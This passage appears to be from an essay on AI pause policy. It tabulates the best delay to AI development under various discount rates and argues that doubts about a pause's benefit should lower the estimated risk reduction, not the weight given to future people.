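| Discount rate per year | Best delay, counting existing people only | Best delay, counting a vast future |
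|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 0.1% | 9 months | 23 years |
| 1% | 1.4 years | 7 years |
| 3% | 2.6 years | none |

In this example, a discount rate of 0.1% a year shortens the long delay by less than half, while a rate of 1% shortens it by about three-quarters. Slight discounting matters much more when a delay would hardly reduce the risk. At 0.1% a year, leaving aside other dangers, a ten-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by about one percentage point to be worthwhile. This is a million times the reduction needed on the undiscounted figures in "Astronomical Waste".

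The argument from unreliable predictions is weaker. We may be unable to predict what people will do in a thousand years, but we can be sure that none will exist if humanity dies out now. The main uncertainty is whether a pause would make AI safer over the next decade or two. Someone who doubts that a pause would help should lower their estimate of how much it reduces the risk, or use a range that includes an increase, rather than give less weight to everyone who would live afterwards.
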